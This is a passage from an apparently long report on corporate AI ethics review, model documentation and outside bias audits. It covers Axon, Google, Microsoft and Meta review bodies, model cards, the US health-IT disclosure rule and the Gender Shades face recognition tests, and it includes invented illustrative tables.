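In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) argued that the technology had become "significantly more accurate" and that rules for its use were clearer. Smith presented the trial as "early-stage field research", not a launch, and wrote that Axon would rather miss people on the list than identify the wrong person, which meets one of the old board's concerns. But Smith gave no error rates, overall or by race, and Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle "can disproportionately impact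 accuracy for darker-skinned individuals". Barry Friedman, who had chaired the old board, asked Axon to publish its evaluations.

The old board had also wanted an open, democratic process before any police force adopted the technology. Edmonton's police commission reviewed the trial in September 2025 and did not object. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy risk assessment on the day the police announced the trial. The commissioner's office said it hadn't approved the project. The police replied that the rules required them only to submit an assessment, not to wait for an answer, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. A fault then stopped the matching for a week. In April 2026, Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that the police still had to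 report on the trial before taking further action.

Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" its new council, but did not say what the council had advised. In October 2026 Axon (2026) announced a camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. The company again cited the council and did not mention face recognition. One version lets officers scan a driving licence and search for warrants in seconds. The old board's concern about who has warrants also applies to this feature, even though it does not match faces.

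### Google's outside council and internal committees

Google published AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google promised to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias. It also listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

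In March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who would meet four times that year to discuss questions such as face recognition and fairness. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. The council never saw a product, so its failure shows only how hard it is to choose members whom staff and the public will accept.

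Google's internal committees did more. In September 2021 Reuters reported that a committee in Google's cloud computing business had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to. The committee feared that a system trained on past lending would repeat discrimination by race and gender. A company-wide council of senior executives had also held back new tools for reading emotions from faces, because people in different cultures express feelings differently. The lending decision is probably the four companies' best example of reviewers preventing bias. The committee questioned the system's purpose and data before anyone built it, which nobody did for the hospital risk score. Outsiders know about the decision only because Google chose to describe it.

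### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Google also reviewed what its researchers published. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its Ethical AI team, co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper argued that large language models learn prejudice from web text, use a great deal of energy, and rely on datasets too big to document properly. Google was building such models, and its managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

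Speaking for Google, Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research, said Gebru and her co-authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. He said the reviewers found that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. By his account, Gebru then set conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone consulted, and Google accepted her resignation.

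Gebru says that Google fired her. By her account, she had approval to submit the paper, but managers later ordered her to retract it without proper discussion or a clear explanation of who objected. She asked for that explanation and offered to agree on a leaving date after her holiday if Google refused. The company ended her employment immediately, citing an email in which she had criticised its record on diversity to colleagues. Other Google researchers said that colleagues often submitted papers at the last minute, and that the review normally looked for confidential information, not gaps in the citations.

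Whether Gebru resigned depends largely on how one reads her conditional offer to leave. More importantly, the two accounts agree that someone had approved the paper before managers objected and that Gebru didn't know who had judged it. A company may reasonably check what its employees publish under its name, but here managers with an interest in the technology decided whether criticism of it could be published, and Gebru couldn't question the reviewers.

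In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added a further review for "sensitive topics" earlier that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis or categorising people by race. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the affair had led some employees to question their place at the company. In February 2021 Google promised clearer procedures for reviewing papers and handling departures. On the same day it fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company.

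In April 2023 the New York Times reported that two reviewers had recommended against releasing Bard, Google's first public chatbot, and that the director in charge of their work had changed their document. The director said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and listed additional risks. Google released Bard as an "experiment", and in early 2024 it broke up the review team she had led.

In February 2025 Google rewrote its AI principles. It kept a commitment to avoid unfair bias but dropped the list of forbidden applications, and it now promises to develop AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. This weakens the position of a reviewer who objects to a weapon, because the reviewer can no longer cite a rule against weapons and must instead debate the benefits and risks with those who want to build it.

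### How Microsoft reviews sensitive uses

At Microsoft, a product team must request a "Sensitive Uses" review if the foreseeable use or misuse of its system could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The hospital risk score would have met the first criterion, since Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives a system that prioritises access to health care as an example.

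The Sensitive Uses team, part of Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, then works with the product team to list the risks. The product team tests for them and adds safeguards, and reviewers check the results before release. For Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, reviewers worried about attackers who hide instructions in documents and about harmful or inaccurate output. Microsoft made the agent ask for approval before certain actions and refuse to judge individual employees' performance or profile people by protected characteristics. The company released the agent to early users in March 2026 and more widely in June.

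Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, went through the same kind of review. Over 250 clinicians from more than two dozen countries helped evaluate it, and Microsoft sought feedback from people of different social and economic backgrounds. These are sensible steps, but the published case study contains no results by race, sex or age, so outsiders can't tell whether the advice is equally good for everyone.

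The team has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026, or nearly two every working day. Almost 30% of the recent cases were systems built for particular customers. Microsoft also put nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through a broader review, in which employees answer a few factual questions and software works out which requirements apply. Microsoft published these totals without saying how many projects reviewers blocked or substantially changed, so they don't show how strict the reviews are.

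Some refusals are public. In an early case, Microsoft turned down a California police department's request for real-time face recognition in body cameras and patrol cars. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* also mentions AI applications that the company says it declined to build or deploy.

In June 2022 Microsoft withdrew tools sold as a way to infer people's emotions from their faces, along with others that guessed attributes such as gender and age. It explained that experts don't agree on what emotions are, and that such inferences may not hold across regions and groups. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had a year to stop using the tools. Microsoft kept some of the technology for Seeing AI, its app for blind people. The withdrawal was a real concession on bias, but Microsoft had already sold the emotion tool for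 years before its review helped to end the practice.

The following March, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's principles to products. The team had about 30 people in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in 2022. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased its overall spending on responsible AI. Platformer also quoted an executive who had told the team that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Scott also co-leads the council that oversees responsible AI at Microsoft. Making one executive responsible for both speed and caution can settle disputes quickly, but it leaves reviewers who are overruled with nobody independent to appeal to.

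Microsoft has promised to pause development and deployment of a model if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, according to its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The promise is part of Microsoft's framework for frontier models, which covers threats to national security and public safety, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary hiring or lending tool that discriminates.

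### Meta's automated reviews

Much of Meta's review system comes from a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The company, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion over privacy violations and to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch. Staff also looked at wider harms, such as risks to children and the spread of falsehoods.

In May 2025 NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* described internal documents on Meta's new risk review process. A product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms for itself that it has done so. heise online's *Internal documents* reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of privacy and integrity reviews, with an exception for the European Union because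 its laws are stricter.

Meta said that it would automate only "low-risk decisions" and keep people for "novel and complex issues". Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, went further in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, saying that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." By his account, people write rules in advance for familiar situations, and software applies them so that nobody has to remember them. This is a reasonable defence for routine matters, because a reviewer with hundreds of similar cases will sometimes forget a step. Microsoft also uses a questionnaire to sort its products.

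It is hard to decide which cases are routine. NPR found that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people, both serious matters. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at the company, told NPR that most engineers and product managers aren't privacy experts and that nobody judges their work mainly on privacy. The software also depends on the product team's answers. The makers of the hospital risk score could truthfully have answered that it didn't use race and predicted costs accurately for Black and White patients, so a rule written for familiar problems might well have cleared it.

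In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in the department that carried out these reviews. Its chief compliance officer, Michel Protti, told staff that automation had made the results more accurate and reliable and that the company needed fewer people. That may be true for simple privacy rules. Meta could check the claim by having experts review a random sample of the projects that the software had cleared, without seeing its decisions, and publishing how many serious risks the software had missed.

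### What insiders can do that outsiders cannot

Reviewers inside a company, or with privileged access to it, can act before a product exists, while outside testers usually have to wait until it is affecting people. The members who resigned from Axon's board still valued having seen what makers of police technology were only thinking about producing. Reviewers with this access can also ask engineers how a system works and get an answer in days or weeks, while a lawsuit takes years.

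The record partly supports this. Google's cloud committee stopped a lending project at the proposal stage, and Axon's board understood body cameras well enough to explain why laboratory accuracy figures were misleading. Such successes are probably more common than they appear, because a product that a company drops early rarely makes the news, but companies also choose which of their refusals to publicize.

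Early access depends on management, though. Axon showed its board a small pilot and then announced something else. A fast review is useful only if the reviewer has time to think, which an instant decision may not allow. Technical knowledge doesn't help much if nobody looks for the right harm. Meta had reviewed its products for years, but it changed how it delivered housing advertisements only after the US government sued it.

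Commercial pressure seems to matter more than who sits on the board. Reviewers prevailed on face matching that Axon wasn't yet building, lending work that Google could do without, and emotion tools that were a small part of Microsoft's business. They lost, or management bypassed them, when Google was racing to release a chatbot and when Axon wanted to respond to a school shooting. These few public cases may not be typical, but they fit what ethics workers at many companies have told researchers about competing with launch dates.

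### Research ethics boards and proposals for a veto

US law already gives some review boards the power that these bodies lack. After the public learned in 1972 that government doctors had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis in order to study the disease, Congress required institutional review boards for much research on human subjects. Under the main federal regulation, known as the Common Rule, a board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members can't vote on projects in which they have a conflict of interest. The board can approve a study, require changes, reject it, or suspend it once it is under way. University officials can't overrule a rejection, though they can block research the board has approved.

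The government enforces these decisions. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, federal officials suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people. Axon's directors faced no comparable penalty for ignoring an 8–4 vote.

In 2013 the law professor Ryan Calo suggested in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* that companies create similar bodies for experiments on their customers. Calo later joined Axon's board and was one of the nine members who resigned. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) list what a company has to decide: the board's responsibilities, its legal form, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. They treat legal form as a separate choice because a company can more easily ignore or abolish its own committee than a separate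 organisation with a contract and guaranteed funding. Meta has set up one such organisation, the Oversight Board, which has its own trust fund and can overrule the company on individual posts but not on new products.

Simply copying research boards would not work very well, because under the Common Rule they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board that followed this rule could have protected the patients whose records went into the hospital risk score, but not those whom the finished score ranked too low. Company boards would also need authority over more than launches. Axon described its Edmonton trial as research and not a launch, so a board with power only over launches could not have stopped it. At a US university, calling the project research would have been a reason to send it to the board.

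A legal veto doesn't guarantee careful review either. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, invented a medical device company and sent three commercial review boards a plan to test a surgical gel on people. Two rejected the plan, but the third approved it. Companies that could choose their own AI review board could likewise look for one that would approve their product. A veto can also make reviewers too cautious, since people blame them for approving harmful products but seldom for blocking useful ones. Four members of Axon's board voted for the drone pilot, which might have saved lives.

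Stanford University has tried a narrower condition, requiring researchers who wanted money from its AI institute to discuss their project's risks to society with a panel before the institute released the funds. According to *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2021), the panel considered 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers who answered a survey said the process had influenced their design. The panel had leverage because its review came before the funding. But the evidence is self-reported, and academics seeking a grant are under less pressure than a company with a rival about to launch.

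A binding veto makes most sense for a few high-stakes uses, such as policing, medical care, hiring and credit, and for boards whose members the company can't dismiss for disagreeing. For other uses, a duty to publish the board's advice and management's reasons for rejecting it would burden companies much less. Such a duty would have required Axon, before any officer in Edmonton switched on a camera, to explain why it thought the technology had met the 2019 conditions and to report error rates by race.

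## Model cards and other documents about AI systems

Documentation is meant to let others check an AI system by recording what the developer built, what it tested and on whom. If Axon published error rates by race, for example, a police force could compare cameras before buying one, and a defence lawyer could question a match. Buyers need this record before they sign a contract, auditors need it to decide what to test again, and a court may need it years later, after the engineers have left. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, treat documents and logs as necessary for any independent assessment of a system.

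Two proposals from 2018 shaped most later practice. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, led by Margaret Mitchell, suggested a short standard document for each trained model, and *Datasheets for Datasets*, led by Timnit Gebru, suggested one for each dataset. Mitchell and Gebru both later led Google's Ethical AI team.

### A model card for a CV-screening tool

A model card has nine parts. Here is how a developer might fill them in for an invented model that sorts applications for customer service jobs.

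| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 2.1, March 2026. Scores CVs from 0 to 100. Runs on another company's language model. |
| Intended use | Helps recruiters decide which CVs to read first. Unsuitable for senior jobs or for rejecting people automatically. |
| Factors (groups and conditions that may affect results) | Sex and age. |
| Metrics | Selection rate, and the share of qualified applicants whom the tool advances. |
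| Evaluation data | 4,000 applications to two employers in 2025. Recruiters who couldn't see names or ages judged who was qualified. |
| Training data | 60,000 applications from 2019 to 2024, with recruiters' decisions on whom to interview. |
| Quantitative analyses | Results by group (below). |
| Ethical considerations | The model may repeat recruiters' past preferences. |
| Caveats and recommendations | No tests by race or disability. Test again if the language model changes. |

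The results by group matter most for finding bias. The impact ratios are calculated separately within each part of the table.

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Qualified applicants advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 2,000 | 800 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
| All women | 2,000 | 680 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |
| | | | | | |
| All under 40 | 2,000 | 800 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
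| All 40 and over | 2,000 | 680 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |
| | | | | | |
| Men under 40 | 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Men 40 and over | 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Women under 40 | 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Women 40 and over | 1,000 | 280 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 240 of 500 (48%) |

The tool passes the four-fifths rule by sex and by age, but fails it for women of 40 and over. Half the applicants in every group were qualified, so weaker applications can't explain the gap. Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to report results for combined groups because results by sex or age alone can hide such gaps. In one of their examples, a smile detector wrongly labelled people as smiling much more often when they were older men.

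An employer who read this card could refuse the tool or demand a fix, and could also see that nobody had tested it by race. But the card doesn't explain why older women do badly. To find out, the employer would need to know more about the training data.

### Datasheets for datasets

Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea of datasheets for datasets from electronics, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet describing its operating limits. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it, and who maintains it.

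For the CV screener, the datasheet's answers on contents might show that women aged 40 and over sent only 4% of the training applications. Its answers on cleaning might show that a script had turned every career break into "months without work", which would penalise many mothers. These faults need different repairs. The datasheet would also state that the labels record whom recruiters chose to interview, a proxy for who would do the job well.

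This works for 60,000 job applications but much less well for the web text used to train a large language model, because nobody can describe everyone who wrote that text or appears in it.

### What developers disclose

In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Fewer than half of the site's models had a card, but those with cards accounted for most downloads. Developers usually described how they had trained a model, but far fewer filled in the sections on evaluation and limitations, where a buyer would look for information about bias.

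The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group of university researchers has published since 2023, covers the largest companies in more detail. Foundation models are large general models that other companies build products on. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. The researchers gathered the information on the other six, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

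| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Companies' reports for seven, researchers' searches for six |

IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or any steps to reduce those risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

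The averages exaggerate the changes from year to year. Scores rose in 2024 partly because companies could disclose new facts in their reports to the index. For 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that several became stricter. The researchers also added companies that disclose little. But some of the 2025 decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 and withheld them in 2025.

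The index is also a poor guide to bias, which none of its 100 indicators mentions by name. Earlier editions covered unintentional harms separately, with bias as an example, but the 2025 edition merged these with deliberate misuse into one set of questions about risk. A company could probably do well on those questions by publishing thorough tests for cyberattacks, even if it published very little about unequal treatment.

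Some developers publish bias test results in their system cards, the long reports that accompany major models. In 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude 4 and OpenAI's for GPT-5 included results on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. A typical question describes an old man and a young man trying to book a taxi with a phone, then asks which was struggling. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A second version adds a sentence that shows who was struggling, to test whether the model will answer against the stereotype when the facts support it.

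A good BBQ score is weak evidence that a model is safe to use for screening CVs. Picking the right option in a short quiz is quite different from ranking hundreds of real applicants. The questions have also been public for years, so a model may have seen them in training. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Facchini cites an experiment in which GPT models avoided ranking women and minority founders last but didn't make them more likely to win. Such a model could look fair on one measure without improving those founders' chances of investment.

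### The US disclosure rule for hospital software

The United States briefly required something like a model card in health care. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies electronic health record software. According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, certified products support care at more than 96% of US hospitals. A December 2023 rule, HTI-1, required developers of these products to give users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool they supplied, such as a sepsis alert. The requirement took effect at the start of 2025.

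The attributes included the tool's developer and funder, its output and intended use, and its training and test data. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the rule also required developers to disclose whether the tool used demographic data. They had to describe their approach to fairness and report how the tool performed, though they could mark some items, such as fairness results on outside data, as unavailable. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that the rule didn't cover software outside the certification programme or tools that hospitals built for themselves.

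This disclosure might have exposed the problem with the hospital risk score if the score had come with certified software. A hospital would have read that the tool predicted cost but was meant to find patients who needed care, and someone might have questioned the mismatch. However, the developer could have truthfully completed the fairness entries by showing that the score predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients.

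In December 2025 ONC proposed removing the requirement, along with many others. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) responded with a letter comparing the attributes to a nutrition label. ONC published its final rule, HTI-5, in October 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reported that the rule was milder overall than the proposal, removing 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34. But the rule still abolished the source attributes requirement and a related duty to manage the tools' risks, both of which end on 28 December 2026.

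According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it.

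ONC's last reason is weak because many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The remaining federal protection that covers them is § 92.210, under which hospitals are expected to identify tools that use inputs such as race or sex. Yet hospitals are losing their right to a document that would have listed those inputs.

### Federal purchasing rules on "unbiased AI"

Elsewhere, the same administration has asked for more documents. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order covering large language models that federal agencies buy. It sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" means that a model should be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should not favour ideological dogmas, of which the order's main example is diversity, equity and inclusion.

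In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, told them what to obtain from vendors. At minimum, agencies must obtain an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report outputs that break the principles, and a model, system or data card. They can ask for more detail, including how the developer tested for bias. A vendor that breaks the contract's terms on the principles may have to pay for the removal of its model.

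"Bias" here means ideological slant. The invented CV screener advances only 48% of qualified women aged 40 and over, but it expresses no political opinion, so it could satisfy both principles. A screener that didn't use a language model would fall outside the order. The two meanings can also conflict. A developer who adjusts an image generator to show more women as doctors might be correcting a stereotype by one definition and adding ideological bias by the other. The order includes a complaint about a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

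Still, the rules give vendors a commercial reason to write model cards, and an agency could use the same contract to ask for results broken down by race or sex.

### When the documented model changes

The CV screener runs on another company's language model, so its developer may not control when the system changes. Facchini tested how long the results of a fairness audit of such a model stay valid. Models from five providers were given a start-up pitch and had to decide whether to invest and how much. The founder's name signalled gender and origin, and the profile listed either an elite or a less prestigious university in one of three countries. These combinations produced 216 founders, and each model assessed each founder 25 times per pitch. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, collecting 248,400 decisions in total.

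Founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 runs on the main pitch. Elite education isn't a legally protected characteristic, and Facchini doesn't argue that the preference is unfair. The preference was useful because it was large enough to track over time. The models also favoured female founders in every run, though sometimes only slightly.

By September 2026, only one of the four models from the first audit, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available in the same way under the same name. The advantage it gave to elite degrees had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the 0.30 advantage it gave to founders with French names over those with White American names had disappeared. Together, the changes were larger than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but with only 36 names in the experiment, no single change was conclusive. The results barely changed over the following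 five weeks.

Replacing a model could change the form of the bias. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave those it funded €30,435 more on average. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often, but gave those it funded only €9,403 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk by about two thirds. The successor also favoured women more strongly, by 0.54 standard deviations instead of 0.19.

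Customers may get little warning of such changes. Facchini read the policies and contracts of the five providers and of a company that hosts DeepSeek's models. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. The longest stated notice period for retiring a model was six months. OpenAI and Mistral both stated this period but gave three months for the models in the study. When Google began sending requests for one Gemini model to its successor, it announced the switch in a changelog, but the model's responses didn't show it.

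The retirements alone show that a certificate for a named model can remain in effect after the model is gone. The evidence that a model's bias changes while its name stays the same is weaker. It comes from one model and one task, the 2025 responses don't show which model produced them, and Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data. An old audit still has some value, since the preference for elite degrees persisted even as its size changed.

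Facchini recommends testing successive models from a provider, recording which version produced each response, and repeating the audit whenever the model changes. This seems more sensible than following a fixed schedule, as New York City does when it lets employers use a hiring audit for up to a year. But it would cost more, and a small employer would need the provider's help to know when to test.

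### Secrecy, cost and unread documents

Developers often object that documentation would give away trade secrets. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult the COMPAS reoffending score even though its developer treated the weighting of the inputs as a trade secret and wouldn't reveal it. The court required a written warning about the secrecy and possible racial disparities. But the objection is much stronger for a model's design than for its results. A competitor could not rebuild the CV screener from the selection rates of men and women. The order on "woke AI" makes a similar distinction, since it tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

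Cost is a fair objection, especially for small developers. Verma and colleagues report that developers see documentation as slow and optional, because they work on several projects at once and nobody enforces a standard. HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, not just the source attributes. Much of the expense of a good model card comes from testing the model on each demographic group, which a careful developer should do anyway.

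ONC was probably right that few doctors read the cards, but a doctor busy with patients is the wrong person to assess a model's training data. Some of the commenters on the rule said the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. A few careful readers can protect many patients if they have the power to reject a product. Nobody seems to have measured how often hospitals rejected or changed a tool because of what its card disclosed, though that figure would have been the best evidence on whether to keep the rule.

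The hardest problem is that a document can be incomplete or untrue. The transparency index gives credit for disclosure, but its researchers can't inspect most of the systems that the disclosures describe. Operating records can reveal more than a developer's description. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in six states, where AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance and vendors earn a share of the savings from denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The gap shows how much depended on human review, though it doesn't prove the AI was wrong, since the system may send every doubtful case to a person. The public learned of the gap only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

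Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. A false entry could then be a breach of contract. Hospitals should also keep their own records of how often staff overrule a tool. A large hospital group can probably insist on such terms. A rural clinic that buys standard software has far less bargaining power, and such clinics gained most from a rule that applied to every certified product.

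## Outside tests of face recognition

A hospital or employer that reads a model card still has to trust the developer's reported results. Outsiders can sometimes test a product themselves by running it on their own cases. Face recognition suits this approach because several companies have sold it online to anyone with an account, and a tester who knows who is in each photograph can easily score the answers.

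### Gender Shades

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested three products that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which made Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru published the results as *Gender Shades* (2018).

About 80% of the people in one widely used collection of test photographs had lighter skin, and 86% in another, so a product could do badly on darker faces and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. They sorted the faces by skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and include people who look very different. They used the six-point Fitzpatrick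 scale, which dermatologists developed to describe how skin reacts to sun, and a dermatologist decided the final labels.

All three products had an overall accuracy between 88% and 94%, but their errors were heavily concentrated among darker-skinned women. IBM's product misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women and almost no lighter-skinned men.

Some parliaments published better photographs than others, so photo quality as well as skin type could have affected the comparison between African and Nordic portraits. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis using only South African members, who had a wide range of skin types, and found the same pattern.

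### The second round of tests

In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions of the three products on the same portraits and added products from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. Their paper, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), examined whether publicly naming a company leads it to fix its product. The table gives the error rates from both rounds.

| Product | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
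|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |

The three companies named in the first round of tests had all improved, mostly on the group on which they had performed worst. Amazon and Kairos, which that round had not named, made no errors on lighter-skinned men in 2018 but did about as badly on darker-skinned women as the other three had a year earlier.

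This is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled experiment. There were only five companies, and Buolamwini and Gebru didn't choose the first three at random. Nobody measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products could also have been improving, from a worse start. The named companies may already have been planning new versions. They also knew what the test looked like, and could have tuned their products for formal portraits of politicians, which would raise their scores more than it improved the products. Still, all three released better versions within months, so the publicity probably had some effect.

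### Amazon's objection about thresholds

Amazon objected in January 2019. Matt Wood, a senior manager in its cloud business, wrote that guessing someone's sex is "facial analysis", a different function from matching a face to an identity. He said that Amazon advised police to accept only matches with at least 99% confidence. He also said that Raji and Buolamwini had tested an outdated version, and that Amazon's own tests of a newer one found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

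Amazon had raised the same point about thresholds against the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) the previous summer. The ACLU had spent $12.33 using Amazon's product, at its default threshold of 80%, to compare members of Congress with 25,000 police photographs. The product wrongly matched 28 members. People of colour made up 39% of the false matches but only about 20% of Congress.

Buolamwini replied that a company whose product fails on some faces in one task should not expect people to trust its other face products without evidence. She and Raji had tested the version on sale at the time as an ordinary customer would use it. Amazon could recommend a threshold to police but did not require it. A few days later a sheriff's office in Oregon, then Amazon's best-known police customer, told the news site Gizmodo that it did not set a threshold.

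Amazon was right that a test of sex classification can't measure how often police would identify the wrong person. Its point about thresholds also matters because the same software can produce many false matches or almost none, depending on the setting. But the defence holds only if police accept that a high threshold will also miss more true matches.

Suppose police search for 200 people from group A and 200 from group B, and only 100 people in each group have a photograph in the database. For each person, the software finds the most similar photograph and gives it a score from 0 to 1. Police see the photograph only if the score reaches the threshold.

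| Threshold | Right person missed, in each group | Wrong person returned, group A | Wrong person returned, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| 0.80 | 5 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| 0.90 | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 spares 50 innocent people a false match, but it also loses police 38 correct matches. Some of those 38 people may have committed serious crimes. At 0.80, police apply the same rule to everyone but still get ten times as many false matches in group B, because the software gives higher scores to pairs of *different* people from that group. Perhaps this is because its developers trained it on fewer faces from group B.

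Police could set a higher threshold for group B alone, but they would miss more correct matches in that group and have to guess an unknown person's ethnicity from a photograph. The better solution is software that tells group B's faces apart more reliably.

### Continuing tests by the US standards agency

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the identification software that Gender Shades did not cover. Developers voluntarily submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on millions of government photographs that outside researchers could not obtain. NIST has run these tests continuously since 2017 and publishes the results by company name.

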